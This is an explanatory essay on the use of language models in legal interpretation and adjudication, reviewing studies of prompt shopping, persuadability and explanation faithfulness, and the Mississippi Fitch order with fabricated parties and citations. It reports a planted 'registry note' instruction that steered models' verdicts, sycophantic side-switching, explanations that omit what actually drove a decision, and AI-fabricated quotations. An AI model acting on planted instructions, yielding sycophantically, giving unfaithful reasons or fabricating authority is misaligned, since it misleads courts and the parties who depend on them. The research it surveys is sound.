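Suppose Snell's insurer wants to cite a chatbot's answer that installing a trampoline is not landscaping. Its lawyer asks Newsom's question and gets a yes. The lawyer then asks whether installing "recreational equipment" is landscaping, whether an ordinary person would "primarily" call it that, and whether it is landscaping "as opposed to construction". If the answer to one of these is no, the lawyer puts that exchange in the brief and leaves out the rest. Purushothama and colleagues call this "prompt shopping".

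A party can search for a wording that produces the answer it wants even when a model is fairly stable. If 3% of wordings change the verdict, as in one of Choi's easier disputes, then 60 of 2,000 paraphrases favour the other side. A lawyer who tried wordings at random would have about a 46% chance of finding one within 20 attempts (1 − 0.97²⁰) and a 95% chance within 100. Software could run all 2,000 in minutes. A low rate of changed verdicts can therefore reassure a neutral judge who asks the model once, but it should not reassure a judge who is shown an answer that a party has picked.

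A judge can do the same thing unintentionally, by rewording a question after a surprising answer and stopping at a comfortable one. Waldon and colleagues started from the two questions Newsom had asked and showed that extremely subtle changes of wording could produce the opposite answers.

Arbel and Hoffman propose that parties name a model in their contract, as they do the state whose law applies. This would stop either side from picking a model after a dispute arises. But naming a model would not settle the wording of a question that nobody foresaw when the contract was signed, so the parties would also need to agree on how to write the question or disclose every version they tried.

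### Usage, commentary or the developer's choices

Newsom wanted to know how people use "landscaping". Even if ChatGPT gave the same answer every time, that answer may instead have reflected what people write about the word, or what OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to do.

When asked what a word such as "landscaping" means, a model continues the prompt in the way that replies to such questions tend to go. The closest examples in its training text are dictionary entries, textbooks and arguments on internet forums. Waldon and colleagues call it a myth that the answer describes a pattern found across all the sentences containing the word in that text. Purushothama and colleagues conclude that a plausible answer probably draws on what people say about language rather than on how they use it.

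People's statements about what a word means can differ a great deal from how they use it. Many web pages insist that a tomato is a fruit, but the people who wrote them presumably still look for tomatoes among the vegetables when they shop. A linguist who wanted evidence of ordinary usage would study shopping lists rather than those pages.

The insurance experiment also shows how much a developer's later training can change a model's answers. Meta published an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in two versions, one trained only to predict text and one trained further to follow instructions. The first answered that the policyholder was covered in 80 of the 138 disputes, and the second in none. Further training of Google's Gemma raised the count from 39 to 131. Presumably neither company designed this training with insurance in mind. These were small models, but shifts this large make it hard to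 maintain that a model's answer simply reflects the text it learned from.

Justin Curl and colleagues argued in *Lawfare* in 2025 that judges should not rely on AI for ordinary meaning because private interests shape the models. In a lawsuit against OpenAI, for example, a court that asked ChatGPT what a disputed word means would be consulting the defendant's product. A dictionary's publisher also makes choices, but it prints them and rarely has a stake in the case.

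Some evidence suggests that models favour governments and corporations more than people do, though nobody has shown that a developer intended it. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) compared models with people on 25 questions about what is reasonable, a word that judges must apply constantly. The models' answers tended to track the human ones but were more favourable to these institutions. On a question about detaining immigrants, a model's response was higher than a person's in about 94% of paired comparisons. The models' answers differed significantly from people's on 19 questions, but only four of the differences were close to that extreme.

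A model's answer may also reflect how the wrong group of people uses a word. Most of its training text is recent, which is a problem for a textualist judge who wants to know what the words of an old law meant when it was passed. Contracts raise a similar problem when the parties come from different trades or countries. In a famous New York case, a Swiss buyer and an American seller disagreed about whether "chicken" included old stewing hens. Arbel and Hoffman acknowledge a "real danger" that models will get such cases wrong because they miss the social context.

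### How closely models match ordinary readers

Researchers can test validity by asking people the same questions. More than 1,300 Americans had already judged the 138 insurance disputes, with about 30 people judging each one. GPT-4 matched their judgments best. Its probabilities accounted for 60% of the variation in how many people thought the policyholder was covered, and predicted the majority's verdict in 83% of disputes. Always answering "covered" would have matched the majority in 61%.

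A court could not expect to do as well as 83%. That figure comes from the phrasing on which GPT-4 matched people best, and the researchers used the human answers to set the cut-off between "covered" and "not covered". However, some of the mismatches may come from sampling error in the survey. If the public splits 60 to 40 on a question, a sample of 30 people will have a majority for the less popular answer about one time in ten.

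Other mismatches between a model's reading and people's are harder to excuse. In one dispute, a sculptor fills her bathtub with paint, and the tub cracks and the paint ruins her walls. Her policy covers "escape of water" from an internal source. GPT-4 strongly favoured coverage, but only 17% of people agreed.

Eric Martínez, a legal scholar, reached a more favourable conclusion from similar numbers. He took questions of ordinary meaning from decided American cases and asked judges, lawyers, laypeople and models to answer them. Purushothama and colleagues report that GPT-4 gave the same answer as most laypeople on 78% of the questions, and on 83% of those with a clear majority. Since judges and lawyers often disagreed with laypeople too, Martínez concluded that models can match the public's consensus at least as often as courts do.

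Purushothama and colleagues accept that the two sets of results are compatible, but think judges should hesitate to trust a tool that is wrong a fifth of the time and doesn't reliably indicate when. Which view is more persuasive depends on what the model replaces. If a judge would otherwise rely on intuition alone, a tool that is equally accurate but errs on different cases would be useful as a second opinion. Martínez's comparison shows that the model and the judges err at similar rates, but not whether they err on the same cases. His questions also came from published cases, so GPT-4 may have seen the courts' answers in training.

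Arbel and Hoffman also object to holding models to a standard that people do not meet. Choi had asked models and people questions about contested words, such as whether a taco is a sandwich. Arbel and Hoffman calculated that a typical person's answer was 21 to 23 percentage points from the average human answer. The models were about as far from that average, at 19.7 points for GPT-4.1 and 24.1 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

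This is a fair reply to anyone who assumes a single judge knows better, but it is a weak argument against surveys, because individual errors largely cancel out in a group. If one person typically misses by 22 points, the average of 30 randomly chosen people should miss by about four (22/√30). Asking the same model 30 times will average out the random part of its error but not a consistent bias.

Newer models still do not clearly match human judgment. Petersen and colleagues found that GPT-5 could diverge from human consensus even when reasoning made its answers more stable, so a judge could rephrase the question and get the same wrong answer each time. But according to Arbel and Hoffman, Johannes Kruse accurately reproduced the answers of 2,835 survey respondents by giving the survey to AI agents with different demographic profiles. In *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025), Arbel found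 that models reproduced the direction of several patterns in lay judgment but often overstated or understated their size. For example, both ordinary people and the models put great weight on a contract's written text. Getting the direction right may be enough to show which of two readings people prefer, but not whether 55% or 85% of them prefer it.

### Words with more than one reasonable meaning

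The difference between 55% and 85% can decide a case because some legal rules apply only when a text is ambiguous. American courts usually read an ambiguous insurance clause against the insurer that wrote it, and textualists generally look at a law's legislative history only if its text is ambiguous. A judge who wrongly thinks a word is clear may not apply the rule that would have settled the dispute.

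Some critics warn of "ambiguity collapse", in which a model gives one confident definition of a word that has several reasonable readings. The user does not see the other readings. If thousands of lawyers and officials ask the same few models, those readings might gradually disappear from legal practice.

Some evidence fits this concern. In *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, the models' answers varied much less than those of the human respondents, even where the averages were similar. An earlier study of the insurance disputes found that InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, predicted more agreement among people than there was. Giving it a few worked examples reduced this error, so better prompting may partly fix the problem. Nobody has yet measured whether alternative readings are disappearing from legal practice in this way.

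Scher gave GPT-4 Turbo legal text from eight cases in the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, and used the model's internal probabilities to classify each text as ambiguous or unambiguous. The classifications differed from the court's in four cases.

Eight cases are too few to estimate reliably how often the model disagrees with the court. With four disagreements out of eight, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 16% to 84%. At 16%, the model would be a useful guide to what the court will say, while at 84% a judge would do better to assume the opposite of its answer. To estimate the rate to within five percentage points, Scher would have needed about 385 cases.

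The comparison also treats the court as right. Scher notes that judges have no agreed test for ambiguity and, citing Justice Brett Kavanaugh, that they differ in how clear they think a text must be to count as unambiguous. A model could disagree with the Ninth Circuit half the time and agree with another court more often. The study is better evidence that researchers can run such a comparison than of how well GPT-4 Turbo would do in a larger one.

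### Guessing what the parties wrote

Critics can always object to the benchmark in these experiments, because a survey or a court may be wrong about what a text means. Arbel and Hoffman avoided this problem for contracts in their 2026 study. They took real contracts, hid a clause that the parties had agreed on, and asked readers to infer its terms from the rest of the contract.

One contract was between a booking agency and a rapper. In the test, the rapper falls shortly before a concert and has to cancel, but the agency still wants its commission. The hidden clause gave the agency its commission unless the agency had been grossly negligent. Guessing among the four possible answers would succeed 25% of the time. About 32% of laypeople chose correctly, while the leading models were right more than 90% of the time.

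Across three such contracts, laypeople averaged 55%, lawyers and judges 59%, and six models from early 2026 averaged 88%. Claude Opus 4.6 made no mistakes. Arbel and Hoffman then tested the models on 119 more contracts, nearly all filed with the US securities regulator in 2025 or 2026, and the models averaged 87%.

Much of this success came from information about what such contracts usually provide. Given only a contract's title and the dispute, the models were still right 68% of the time. In the larger set, they recovered 94% of the clauses that followed standard practice but 60% of those that departed from it. The 60% is well above guessing, so the models did get some information from the text of each deal. But parties who have negotiated an unusual term have the greatest need for a court to notice it.

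The models also tended to make the same mistakes. All six got the same five contracts wrong, and a review done largely by another model found that each of the five clauses reversed a usual rule. In *Deleon*, Newsom took some comfort from the fact that three chatbots agreed, but three matching answers are weaker evidence than three independent opinions if models trained on similar text share their errors.

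The models could also get a detail wrong after reaching the correct verdict. In the third contract, a drinks company had to pay for extra bottles it had said it would need. The models correctly decided that the supplier could demand payment in 84 runs, but chose the wrong price in all 84. People did much better on the price question.

This is the best evidence so far for using models in interpretation, because it involves recent models, known answers and a comparison with lawyers. It applies most directly to a term that both parties agreed on but failed to write down. Arbel and Hoffman say that we can learn little from it about gaps that the parties left because they disagreed, where there is no shared intention to recover. It also tests whether models can identify what two parties intended. A model could do that very well and still be mediocre at answering the question in *Deleon*, which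 was how the public would understand a phrase in the sentencing guidelines.

### How dictionaries, text searches and surveys compare

The usual alternatives have serious weaknesses too. Dictionaries define words in isolation, and old ones often copied definitions from earlier editions, so they may not show how people spoke when a law was passed. Scher also describes "dictionary shopping", in which judges choose whichever definition suits them and seldom explain why. This resembles prompt shopping, but there are only so many dictionaries, while a chatbot accepts an unlimited number of questions. An opponent can also look up the same dictionary entry years later, whereas a chatbot's provider may have replaced the model by the time of an appeal.

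Some judges search a corpus, a large database of real text, to see how people have used a word. This comes closer to evidence of usage than a chatbot's answer, and anyone can read the examples and dispute how a judge counted them. A corpus can also cover the right period, which would help with a tariff law from 1883. But how often words appear together is an imperfect guide to meaning. Scher's example is "pilot" and "driver", which have similar meanings but tend to appear among different words. Someone also has to decide which examples count, which can reintroduce the judgment the search was supposed to replace.

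A survey can show directly how ordinary people understand a word or phrase. At a Supreme Court hearing, Chief Justice John Roberts suggested that the most useful way to settle questions about a law's meaning might be to poll 100 ordinary speakers of English. Justice Neil Gorsuch cited a survey in his dissent in *Pulsifer v. United States* (2024), a case about the word "and" in a sentencing law. A poll of 100 people has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so it can identify a clear majority but can't settle a close question.

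Surveys can cost thousands of dollars, and the people who answer may not represent the public. Neither a survey nor a chatbot can question the people who bought tomatoes in 1883. Survey respondents can also favour the first option or the answer that seems expected of them. Models show similar effects, as in the insurance experiment, where reversing the options or asking for agreement changed their answers. But survey researchers have had decades to develop ways of detecting and reducing these biases, and courts have experience of arguing about them.

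In a dispute about present-day usage, a well-designed survey is better evidence than a chatbot's answer. But nobody will pay for a survey in a small case, where the realistic alternative to a model is a dictionary and the judge's intuition. Models may well help in such cases, but the experiments do not yet justify treating their answers as evidence of what the public thinks.

Waldon and colleagues suggest that judges use models to find arguments they have overlooked instead of asking for a definition. In *Snell*, a judge could have asked for the best reasons for and against counting a trampoline as landscaping, along with examples that each dictionary definition handles badly. The model's answer might still favour one side or omit a good argument. But a judge can see without the model's help that accent lights are not a natural feature, and can decide what that implies for the definition.

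## Letting a model decide a case and give reasons

A judge who asks a model for the best arguments on each side still decides the case, but some organisations have begun to let models decide too. University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* describes AI-driven arbitration platforms, including one from the American Arbitration Association, that promise faster and much cheaper decisions in private disputes. The best evidence that a model could decide a case competently comes from repeating, with models, experiments that researchers had already run on federal judges.

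### A war crimes appeal and a car accident

The legal scholars Spamann and Klöhn asked 31 US federal judges to decide an appeal modelled on a real war crimes case. The defendant, a commander, had supplied an army that committed atrocities, and the question was whether the prosecution had to prove that he had specifically directed his help towards the crimes. Half of the judges received an earlier decision that required no such proof, which favoured upholding the conviction, and the other half received one that required it. The researchers also varied the defendant's character, so that in some versions he regretted the violence and worked for reconciliation after the war, and in others he ridiculed the tribunal.

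In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-4o an appeal that judges had also decided, 25 times in each of four versions that varied the precedent and the defendant's character. The model followed the precedent, and the defendant's character had no significant effect on its decisions. The judges were harder on the unrepentant defendant but were not significantly affected by the precedent. The model and the judges differed most when precedent favoured convicting the remorseful defendant. GPT-4o upheld his conviction every time, but only about 40% of the judges did. Law students in a later run of the experiment decided much as the model did.

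Thirty-one judges is a small sample to divide among four versions. The precedent was also persuasive rather than binding, so judges could depart from it without breaking any rule.

Klerman and Spamann gave 61 federal judges a more ordinary problem. Beatrice Parker had been severely injured as a passenger in a friend's car, and a court had valued her pain, scarring and loss of enjoyment of life at $750,000. Kansas law capped such damages at $250,000 and Nebraska law did not, so the judges had to decide which state's law applied.

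In half of the versions, the judge sat in Wyoming, where courts follow a simple rule and apply the law of the state where the accident happened. In the other half, the judge sat in South Dakota, where courts apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute. Klerman and Spamann took this to be the state where both friends lived, which was never the state of the accident. They also varied which friend was more likeable.

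Fifty-two percent of the judges reached the result that the researchers had defined as correct. In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-5 the full file 25 times for each of the eight versions, and it reached that result in all 200 runs. They also read its short opinions and found them clear and accurate. Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100%. Older models ranged from 92% for Gemini 2.5 Pro down to 50% for GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Scout.

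Neither GPT-5 nor the judges favoured the more likeable friend, but the judges do seem to have disliked the cap. They applied Kansas law 31% of the time, while the researchers' reading of the law called for it 46% of the time. Posner and Saran think other judges mistook which state Parker lived in. The judges had 50 minutes and no clerks, so they may do better in real cases.

Some models did respond to the defendant's character in the war crimes appeal. Llama 4 Scout favoured the remorseful defendant, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was harsher on him at one of two temperature settings. Posner and Saran suggest that GPT-4o missed the cues because it worked from summaries of the longest documents, but by their own description the cues were in the agreed facts and the briefs, which GPT-4o received in full. It seems safer to say that some models ignore sympathy than that models in general do.

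### What the tidy cases leave out

In both experiments, somebody had settled the facts before the judge or the model began. The war crimes file contained a statement of agreed facts, and the accident file contained an earlier judge's findings, including the dollar value of Parker's pain. Trial judges spend much of their time deciding which witness to believe and what a document proves, and the experiments did not test how well a model does this. The accident file also included every case and statute that the parties cited, so GPT-5 did not have to find any law.

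Even after 200 correct runs, the error rate could plausibly be as high as 1.5% by the 3/*n* rule, and that limit applies only to further runs on the same eight sets of documents. Posner and Saran accept that running one model many times is more like questioning one person repeatedly than consulting 200 judges.

They also doubt that the South Dakota versions have a single right answer. Under the state's standard, judges must consider where the injury happened, where the conduct that caused it took place, where the parties lived and where their relationship was centred. One judge chose Kansas law, although both friends lived in Nebraska, because they had rented the car and crashed in Kansas and Parker had been treated there. This is scored as an error in the experiment, but many lawyers would call it a reasonable use of an open-ended standard.

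Leaving those versions out makes the comparison fairer. The judges averaged about 77% across the four Wyoming versions, which reduces GPT-5's lead from 48 percentage points to 23. That is still a large lead on a basic legal rule.

GPT-4.1 got every South Dakota case right and every Wyoming case wrong, apparently because it applied the law of the friends' home state regardless of the court's own rule. A test that used only South Dakota cases would have found no errors.

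Models perform less well on harder questions. Posner and Saran cite an experiment by Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, who asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 which party should win various legal disputes. Even with the temperature set to zero, some models gave inconsistent answers to as many as half of the questions.

Models can also give consistent answers individually and still disagree with one another. In Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract*, researchers asked five models whether someone should break a contract to take a more profitable deal if they can fully compensate the other side. In the baseline condition, GPT-5 recommended breaking the contract 100% of the time and Claude Opus 4.1 only 3.9% of the time. The researchers asked for advice, not a ruling, but if a court adopted either model for similar questions, its choice of model would in effect decide the answer.

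Many legal standards are open in this way, including the duty to act reasonably. Arbel (2025), in *The Silicon Reasonable Person*, notes that critics often accuse judges of relying on elite intuitions when they declare what ordinary people would think. A model might be a useful check on those intuitions, but it would need to be tested against ordinary people's judgments, and neither of Posner and Saran's experiments included any.

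### Whether a judge should always follow the rule

Lawyers call it formalism when a judge applies only legal rules. Legal realists reply that judges also respond to fairness and policy, and many realists think judges should.

A formalist would say that GPT-5 was the better judge in Parker's case. Kansas had chosen to cap damages, and a judge who avoids the cap by picking Nebraska law overrides that choice for one plaintiff. Posner and Saran mention a study of bail in New York, where the law required judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would not return to court, but many also considered how serious the crime was. The study found that using a statistical model to predict this risk could have cut jailing by about 42% without increasing crime.

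Realists can point out that rules fit some cases badly. The Kansas Supreme Court struck down the cap in 2019, soon after the judges took part in the experiment, so those who resisted it had in a sense anticipated the change in law. But that court openly explained why the cap was unconstitutional, while most opinions in the experiment did not mention the cap's effect. The judges' shortfall in applying the cap was also larger under South Dakota's vague standard (17 percentage points) than under Wyoming's rule (8 points), as one would expect if some of them were using the standard's vagueness to hide their resistance to the cap.

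Eric Posner, a law professor at the University of Chicago, thinks the models' resemblance to law students makes them less suited to judging. "Would you want law students to be judges?" he asked in an April 2026 lecture. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran argue that if formalism made GPT-4o a better judge than human judges, law students would be better judges too, which few people believe.

This argument is weaker than it looks, because people prefer experienced judges for many qualities that the experiment did not measure, such as skill at running a trial and assessing witnesses. Students could be better than judges at applying an unfamiliar precedent within an hour and still be worse judges overall.

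More seriously, how strictly a model follows legal rules may depend on a sentence in its instructions. In *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, Katz and Zamir (2026) compared three models with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges, in six experiments with about 50,000 decisions. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law and disregarded the legal rules when told to decide by what was just, whereas people balanced the two. Whoever writes the instructions for such a model would therefore be choosing how it weighs law against justice in every case it decides.

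In *Judge AI*, however, telling GPT-4o to decide as a legal realist changed its explanation but not its decision, and it still upheld the remorseful defendant's conviction every time. Naming a school of thought may be a weaker instruction than telling a model to do justice, or the war crimes case may have left less room for discretion. Either way, a court could not assume that a model had followed an instruction about how to judge just because its opinion used the right vocabulary.

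### How far good advocacy sways a model

A judge should be open to persuasion, since a hearing is pointless if nothing the parties say can change the result. But the result should not depend too heavily on who has the better advocate. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) measured how models balance these two requirements.

The study used 15 appeals on which the real judges had disagreed, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four models acted as advocates and wrote 1,200 arguments, each for one side. Twenty models or versions of models then acted as judges. In each of about 24,000 trials, the judging model received the facts, the legal question and one argument per side, always from two different advocates.

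Because every advocate argued both sides of every case, each should win half the time if only the merits matter. Suttle and Lillis therefore measure persuadability by how far the results depart from an even split:

*p* = |*m*₁ − *m*₂| / 2*n*

Here *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the number of trials each advocate wins, and *n* is the number of trials between them. If one advocate wins 75% of the time, *p* is 0.25.

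All twenty judges were persuadable. On average, the stronger advocate won between 58% and about 70% of the time, depending on the judge. When GPT-5.1, the most persuasive advocate, faced GPT-4o, the least persuasive, it won between 63% and just over 90% of the time. Suttle and Lillis then reran the trials between these two with the order of the parties and their arguments reversed. The table gives results for five of the judges. Google withdrew Gemini 3 Pro before the second test, so the figure for that test is for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

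| Judge | Strongest advocate's wins against the weakest | Results that changed with the order |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 67% | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 | 72% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 18% |
| DeepSeek 3.1, no reasoning | 90% | 16% |
| GPT-5 nano, minimal reasoning | 63% | 58% |

GPT-5 nano has the lowest persuadability score in the first column, but the second column suggests that it could barely tell a good argument from a bad one. A low persuadability score is reassuring only if the model also gives the same answer when the order changes.

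Some of the changes in the second column are probably due to chance. Without any arguments, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave its usual answer 92% of the time, so two identical runs could disagree in up to about 15% of cases (2 × 0.92 × 0.08). Its 11% in that column may therefore be entirely due to chance. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the same calculation gives at most 6%, so the order of the arguments probably did change some of its rulings.

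Being moved by a better argument is not a fault in itself, since an advocate may win by noticing a point that the other side missed. Suttle and Lillis tested this by having an advocate argue against a copy of itself that had not seen a summary of the arguments from the real case. The better-informed copy won more often in all eight match-ups, though usually by a small margin, so legal content explains at least part of the effect.

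Two law graduates also compared pairs of arguments and said which would be more likely to persuade a judge. Both rated GPT-5.1 highest, as the models had, but neither rated GPT-4o lowest. The models may be responding to something that people do not value. But the graduates agreed with each other on only 100 of 180 pairs, so their judgments are a weak standard for comparison. Suttle and Lillis also did not measure how much the same arguments would sway human judges, who presumably also rule more often for better advocates.

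A judge who disagrees with a chatbot about a case and argues back may, with some models, end up hearing their own opinion repeated. Suttle and Lillis gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 cases with an argument against the side it had originally favoured. It changed sides 11% of the time when it was not shown its earlier answer, but 55% of the time when the same argument was presented as a user's reply to that answer. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy, meaning undue agreement with the user. GPT-5.1 did not show this weakness. It changed sides 17% of the time in the first condition and 11% in the second.

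### False premises and planted instructions

Models can also accept false statements about the law. In Ho and Martin's replay of *TikTok Inc. v. Garland*, one did so when a question misstated the holding of *Holder*, a leading case on how far courts should defer to the government on national security. When asked about another precedent, *Lamont*, the same model, playing the government's lawyer, immediately made arguments that the real lawyer had made only after a judge pressed him.

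This was a single demonstration, so it can't be used to estimate an error rate. It does show that a model can argue law skilfully and fail to check a premise in the same session. If a model were deciding the case, the opposing lawyer would normally correct a misstated holding, but not when one side has no lawyer or when the mistake comes from the judge's own question.

Ho and Martin also had a model write questions for the judges to ask. The model's questions gave each issue about as much attention as the briefs did, whereas judges often use a hearing to ask about what the parties have avoided. A model that decides cases might also follow the briefs' emphasis and overlook a point that neither side wanted to raise.

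A dishonest party could go further and hide an instruction in its documents. In *Cited but Not Consulted*, Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026) added a fake "registry note" to the facts of human rights cases, with an instruction to find a violation whatever the facts were. Five fairly small models gave the instructed verdict in 73.3% to 96.4% of cases.

Those figures overstate the harm, because the models would have found a violation in many of the cases anyway. The verdicts with and without the note differed in 18.5% to 41.4% of cases, and even the lower rate would be unacceptable in a court.

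### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

A model's stated reasons are faithful if they are the ones that produced its answer. Barez and colleagues say a faithful explanation must identify every causally important factor and correctly describe how those factors led to the decision. A legally sound explanation can be unfaithful if the model reached its decision in some other way.

The reasons a model writes can affect its verdict only if they come first. Even then, the model's calculations may already favour one side before it starts writing, and the reasons may simply lead up to that result.

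One way to detect unfaithful reasons is to add a hint, such as "the answer is C", to a question and check whether the model's explanation mentions using it. Barez and colleagues report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's explanations did so only about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's about 39%. Both models are now old, and Barez and colleagues also cite a warning that such tests can overstate the problem.

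In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran told GPT-4o to take sympathy into account. The choice of precedent then no longer had a significant effect on its decisions, but it still cited precedent in 89% of its explanations. When they asked it to assess the trial court's judgment as a legal scholar instead of as a judge, the defendant's character did affect its answers, oddly in favour of convicting the more sympathetic man, but none of its explanations mentioned this.

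### What happens when researchers swap the legal authority

Sadhu and colleagues developed a more direct test, which keeps the facts of a case the same and changes the law. In their worked example, prison staff read a detainee's private medical letters without his consent. The model first decides whether this violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life, and then whether it violated Article 3, which prohibits torture and inhuman treatment. A model that applies the articles should find a violation of Article 8 but probably not of Article 3.

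They ran versions of this test on seven models and four sets of legal texts. The models named the correct authority in 66.7% to 100% of their outputs, but changing the authority changed the verdict much less often:

- In human rights cases and a task on the subject matter of US Supreme Court opinions, the verdict changed 30.0% to 76.7% of the time.
- In confidentiality agreements, where the researchers swapped one contractual obligation for another, it changed 43.3% to 50.0% of the time.
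- In CaseHOLD, where a model has to pick the missing holding of a cited case, they replaced the case's name with "Doe v. Roe". The answer changed 0% to 21.7% of the time.

An unchanged verdict can be legitimate, because the same facts may violate both articles or neither. In CaseHOLD, the surrounding passage is often enough to identify the holding, so a lawyer who read it with the case name blacked out might well choose the same answer. The 0% to 21.7% range is therefore weak evidence about whether models follow precedent.

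To address this objection, Sadhu and colleagues looked separately at cases where the two authorities required different answers. For confidentiality agreements, there were 12 such cases out of 30. The models changed their verdict in only 50.0% to 66.7% of them, so a third to a half of the time they gave the same answer under both authorities when the right answers differed.

The overall rates are hard to interpret. A perfect model would have changed its verdict in exactly those 12 cases, or 40% of the sample. The models changed theirs at a similar overall rate, 43.3% to 50.0%, but they missed several changes they should have made and made others they should not have. Some of these failures may be mistakes about the contract rather than unfaithful reasoning, since the models answered only 57.7% to 76.7% of the contract questions correctly.

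The legal authority clearly had some effect. In the main human rights comparison, changing the article changed the verdict 31.0% to 58.6% of the time, while just rewording the question changed it 13.8% to 23.3% of the time in the five models given both tests.

The samples were small, with 30 cases in each main comparison. One model's rate of 31.0% has a 95% confidence interval from 13.8% to 48.3%. All seven models were open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters, so leading commercial models might do better. The largest had the highest rate on the Supreme Court task, 76.7%, but only 40.0% on human rights cases. The prompt also included an instruction to name an authority, which partly explains why the models nearly always did. The results are still good reason not to treat a correctly named article as proof that the article decided the case.

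### When explanations do predict what a model will do

Other evidence is more favourable to models' explanations. If an explanation reveals how a model decides, it should help people predict the model's answers to similar questions. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

A model might first say whether a patient has heart disease and explain why. Five other models then predicted what it would say about a patient who differed in one or two respects, such as age. They made each prediction with and without the explanation. If *a*₀ is their accuracy without it and *a*₁ their accuracy with it, the score is

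(*a*₁ − *a*₀) / (1 − *a*₀)

An explanation that raises the accuracy of predictions about a model's behavior from 80% to 84% scores 20%, because it closes a fifth of the gap to perfect prediction. Across 7,000 pairs of questions, the 18 models scored between 11.0% and 36.5%, so their explanations contained information about how they would behave.

Much of that information did not depend on a model's knowledge of itself. Mayne and colleagues also tested explanations from a different model that had given the same answer. In the GPT-5 family, for example, these scored 31.7%, compared with 35.9% for the models' own explanations. A sensible explanation from almost any source seems to help a good deal, and the model's own helps a little more.

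Between about 5% and 15% of explanations, depending on the model, were worse than none because they led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue and explained that it would not take active measures when the numbers were equal. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve.

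The questions came from medical and business records, census data and moral dilemmas, not from legal cases. Explanations were most helpful for predicting diagnoses of diabetes, with an average score of 42.8%, and least helpful for the dilemmas, at 6.0%. Legal cases that depend on fairness or reasonableness are probably more like the dilemmas, though nobody has run the same test on them.

### Where the law requires reasons

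In many legal systems, a person affected by an official decision has a right to be given reasons for it. Suttle and Lillis cite the administrative lawyer Peter Cane, who says the right to a fair hearing includes a reasoned decision that takes account of the evidence and answers the parties' arguments. Other people can also learn from a published opinion how the court is likely to treat them.

Unfaithful reasons can still serve some of these purposes, because an appeal tests the stated reasons, whatever produced the result. But if a judge or a model ruled against a tenant because of their nationality and then wrote a sound paragraph about the lease, the appeal court would see only that paragraph. Unfaithful reasons also mislead anyone who relies on them to plan, as GPT-5.2's principle about active measures would have done.

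Posner said of AI judges that "it's not clear that the reasons are the motivations for their actual decisions", according to University of Chicago Law School. His own war crimes experiment suggests that the same is true of human judges. The judges were harder on the unrepentant defendant, but none of them mentioned sympathy in their reasons. Three of the 31 wrote reasons that supported the opposite of their own decision, though the judges had a one-hour limit. GPT-4o made no such mistake in 100 decisions.

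Requiring reasons may nevertheless improve a person's decisions more than a model's. A judge sometimes finds that an opinion "won't write", meaning that the result can't be justified in writing, and changes the result. Katz and Zamir found that requiring reasons had little effect on models' decisions, in contrast to people's. If a model would have reached the same result without giving reasons, the requirement produces a written explanation but does not improve the decision. Katz and Zamir tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, so their finding may not hold for newer models that reason at length before they answer.

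One advantage models have over judges is that they can decide a case again with one fact changed and no memory of the first ruling. If a model rules against a tenant because the rent was late, the tenant's lawyer could change only the payment date and see whether the ruling changes. This test would require access to the same version of the model and repeated runs to rule out chance.

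## How errors pass lawyers, clerks and judges

Courts that use language models mostly rely on people to catch the models' mistakes. Lawyers check their own briefs and their opponents', a law clerk checks the judge's draft, the judge reads it, and an appeals court can review the result. In *Jackson Federation of Teachers v. Fitch*, a Mississippi case, false statements got past the judge and his staff, and one remained after the judge corrected his order.

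### A draft order in Mississippi

In June 2025 a group of teachers, students and others sued to stop a new state law restricting diversity, equity and inclusion programmes in public schools and universities. On 20 July, Judge Henry Wingate issued a temporary restraining order, which blocked the law until the court could hear more argument.

According to *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge's orders cite fabricated parties* (Robinson, 2026), the order listed 11 plaintiffs who were not parties to the case and two officials whom nobody had sued in the roles it gave them. It stated without evidence that three institutions had already cancelled programmes because of the law. It also quoted four phrases that are not in the law and cited declarations by four people who do not appear in the record.

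Wingate explained what had happened only after Senator Chuck Grassley asked whether AI was involved. In a letter to the federal courts' administrative office, Wingate (2025) wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, as a "foundational drafting assistant" to compile public information about the case.

He did not trace particular errors to the tool, but some look like a model produced them. *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate* (Arrington, 2026) lists "race or sex stereotyping" and "race or sex scapegoating" among the false quotations. A 2020 executive order on diversity training defines both terms. A model writing about this kind of law could easily have filled in wording common in similar laws.

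The clerk could have caught the false parties by comparing the draft with the complaint, and the false quotations by searching the text of the law. Wingate's chambers normally put every draft through several levels of review, including a cite-checking tool. But Wingate said this early draft went onto the docket, the court's public file, before that review. He blamed "a lapse in human oversight" and did not say whether he had read the draft.

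The state's lawyers reported the errors on 22 July. The next day the court replaced the order with a corrected version, which it also dated 20 July.

The corrected version still cited *Cousins v. School Board of City of Norfolk*, 503 F.2d 422 (4th Cir. 1974), a case that does not exist. The news site Mississippi Today soon questioned the citation, and The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a legal blog, repeated the point on 30 July.

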